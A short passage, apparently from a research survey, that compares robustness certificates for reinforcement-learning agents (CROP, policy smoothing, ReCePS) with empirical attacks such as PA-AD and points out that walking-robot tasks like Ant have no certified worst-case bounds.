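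These certificates cover agents that average over noise or add noise to their observations, not the unmodified agents that Qiaoben and colleagues or Sun, Zheng and colleagues attacked. The experiments with CROP, policy smoothing and ReCePS also don't include walking robots, so the known bounds on the robots' worst case come almost entirely from attacks. PA-AD lowered the Ant agent's score far more than earlier attacks had, and no certificate shows how much further that score could fall.
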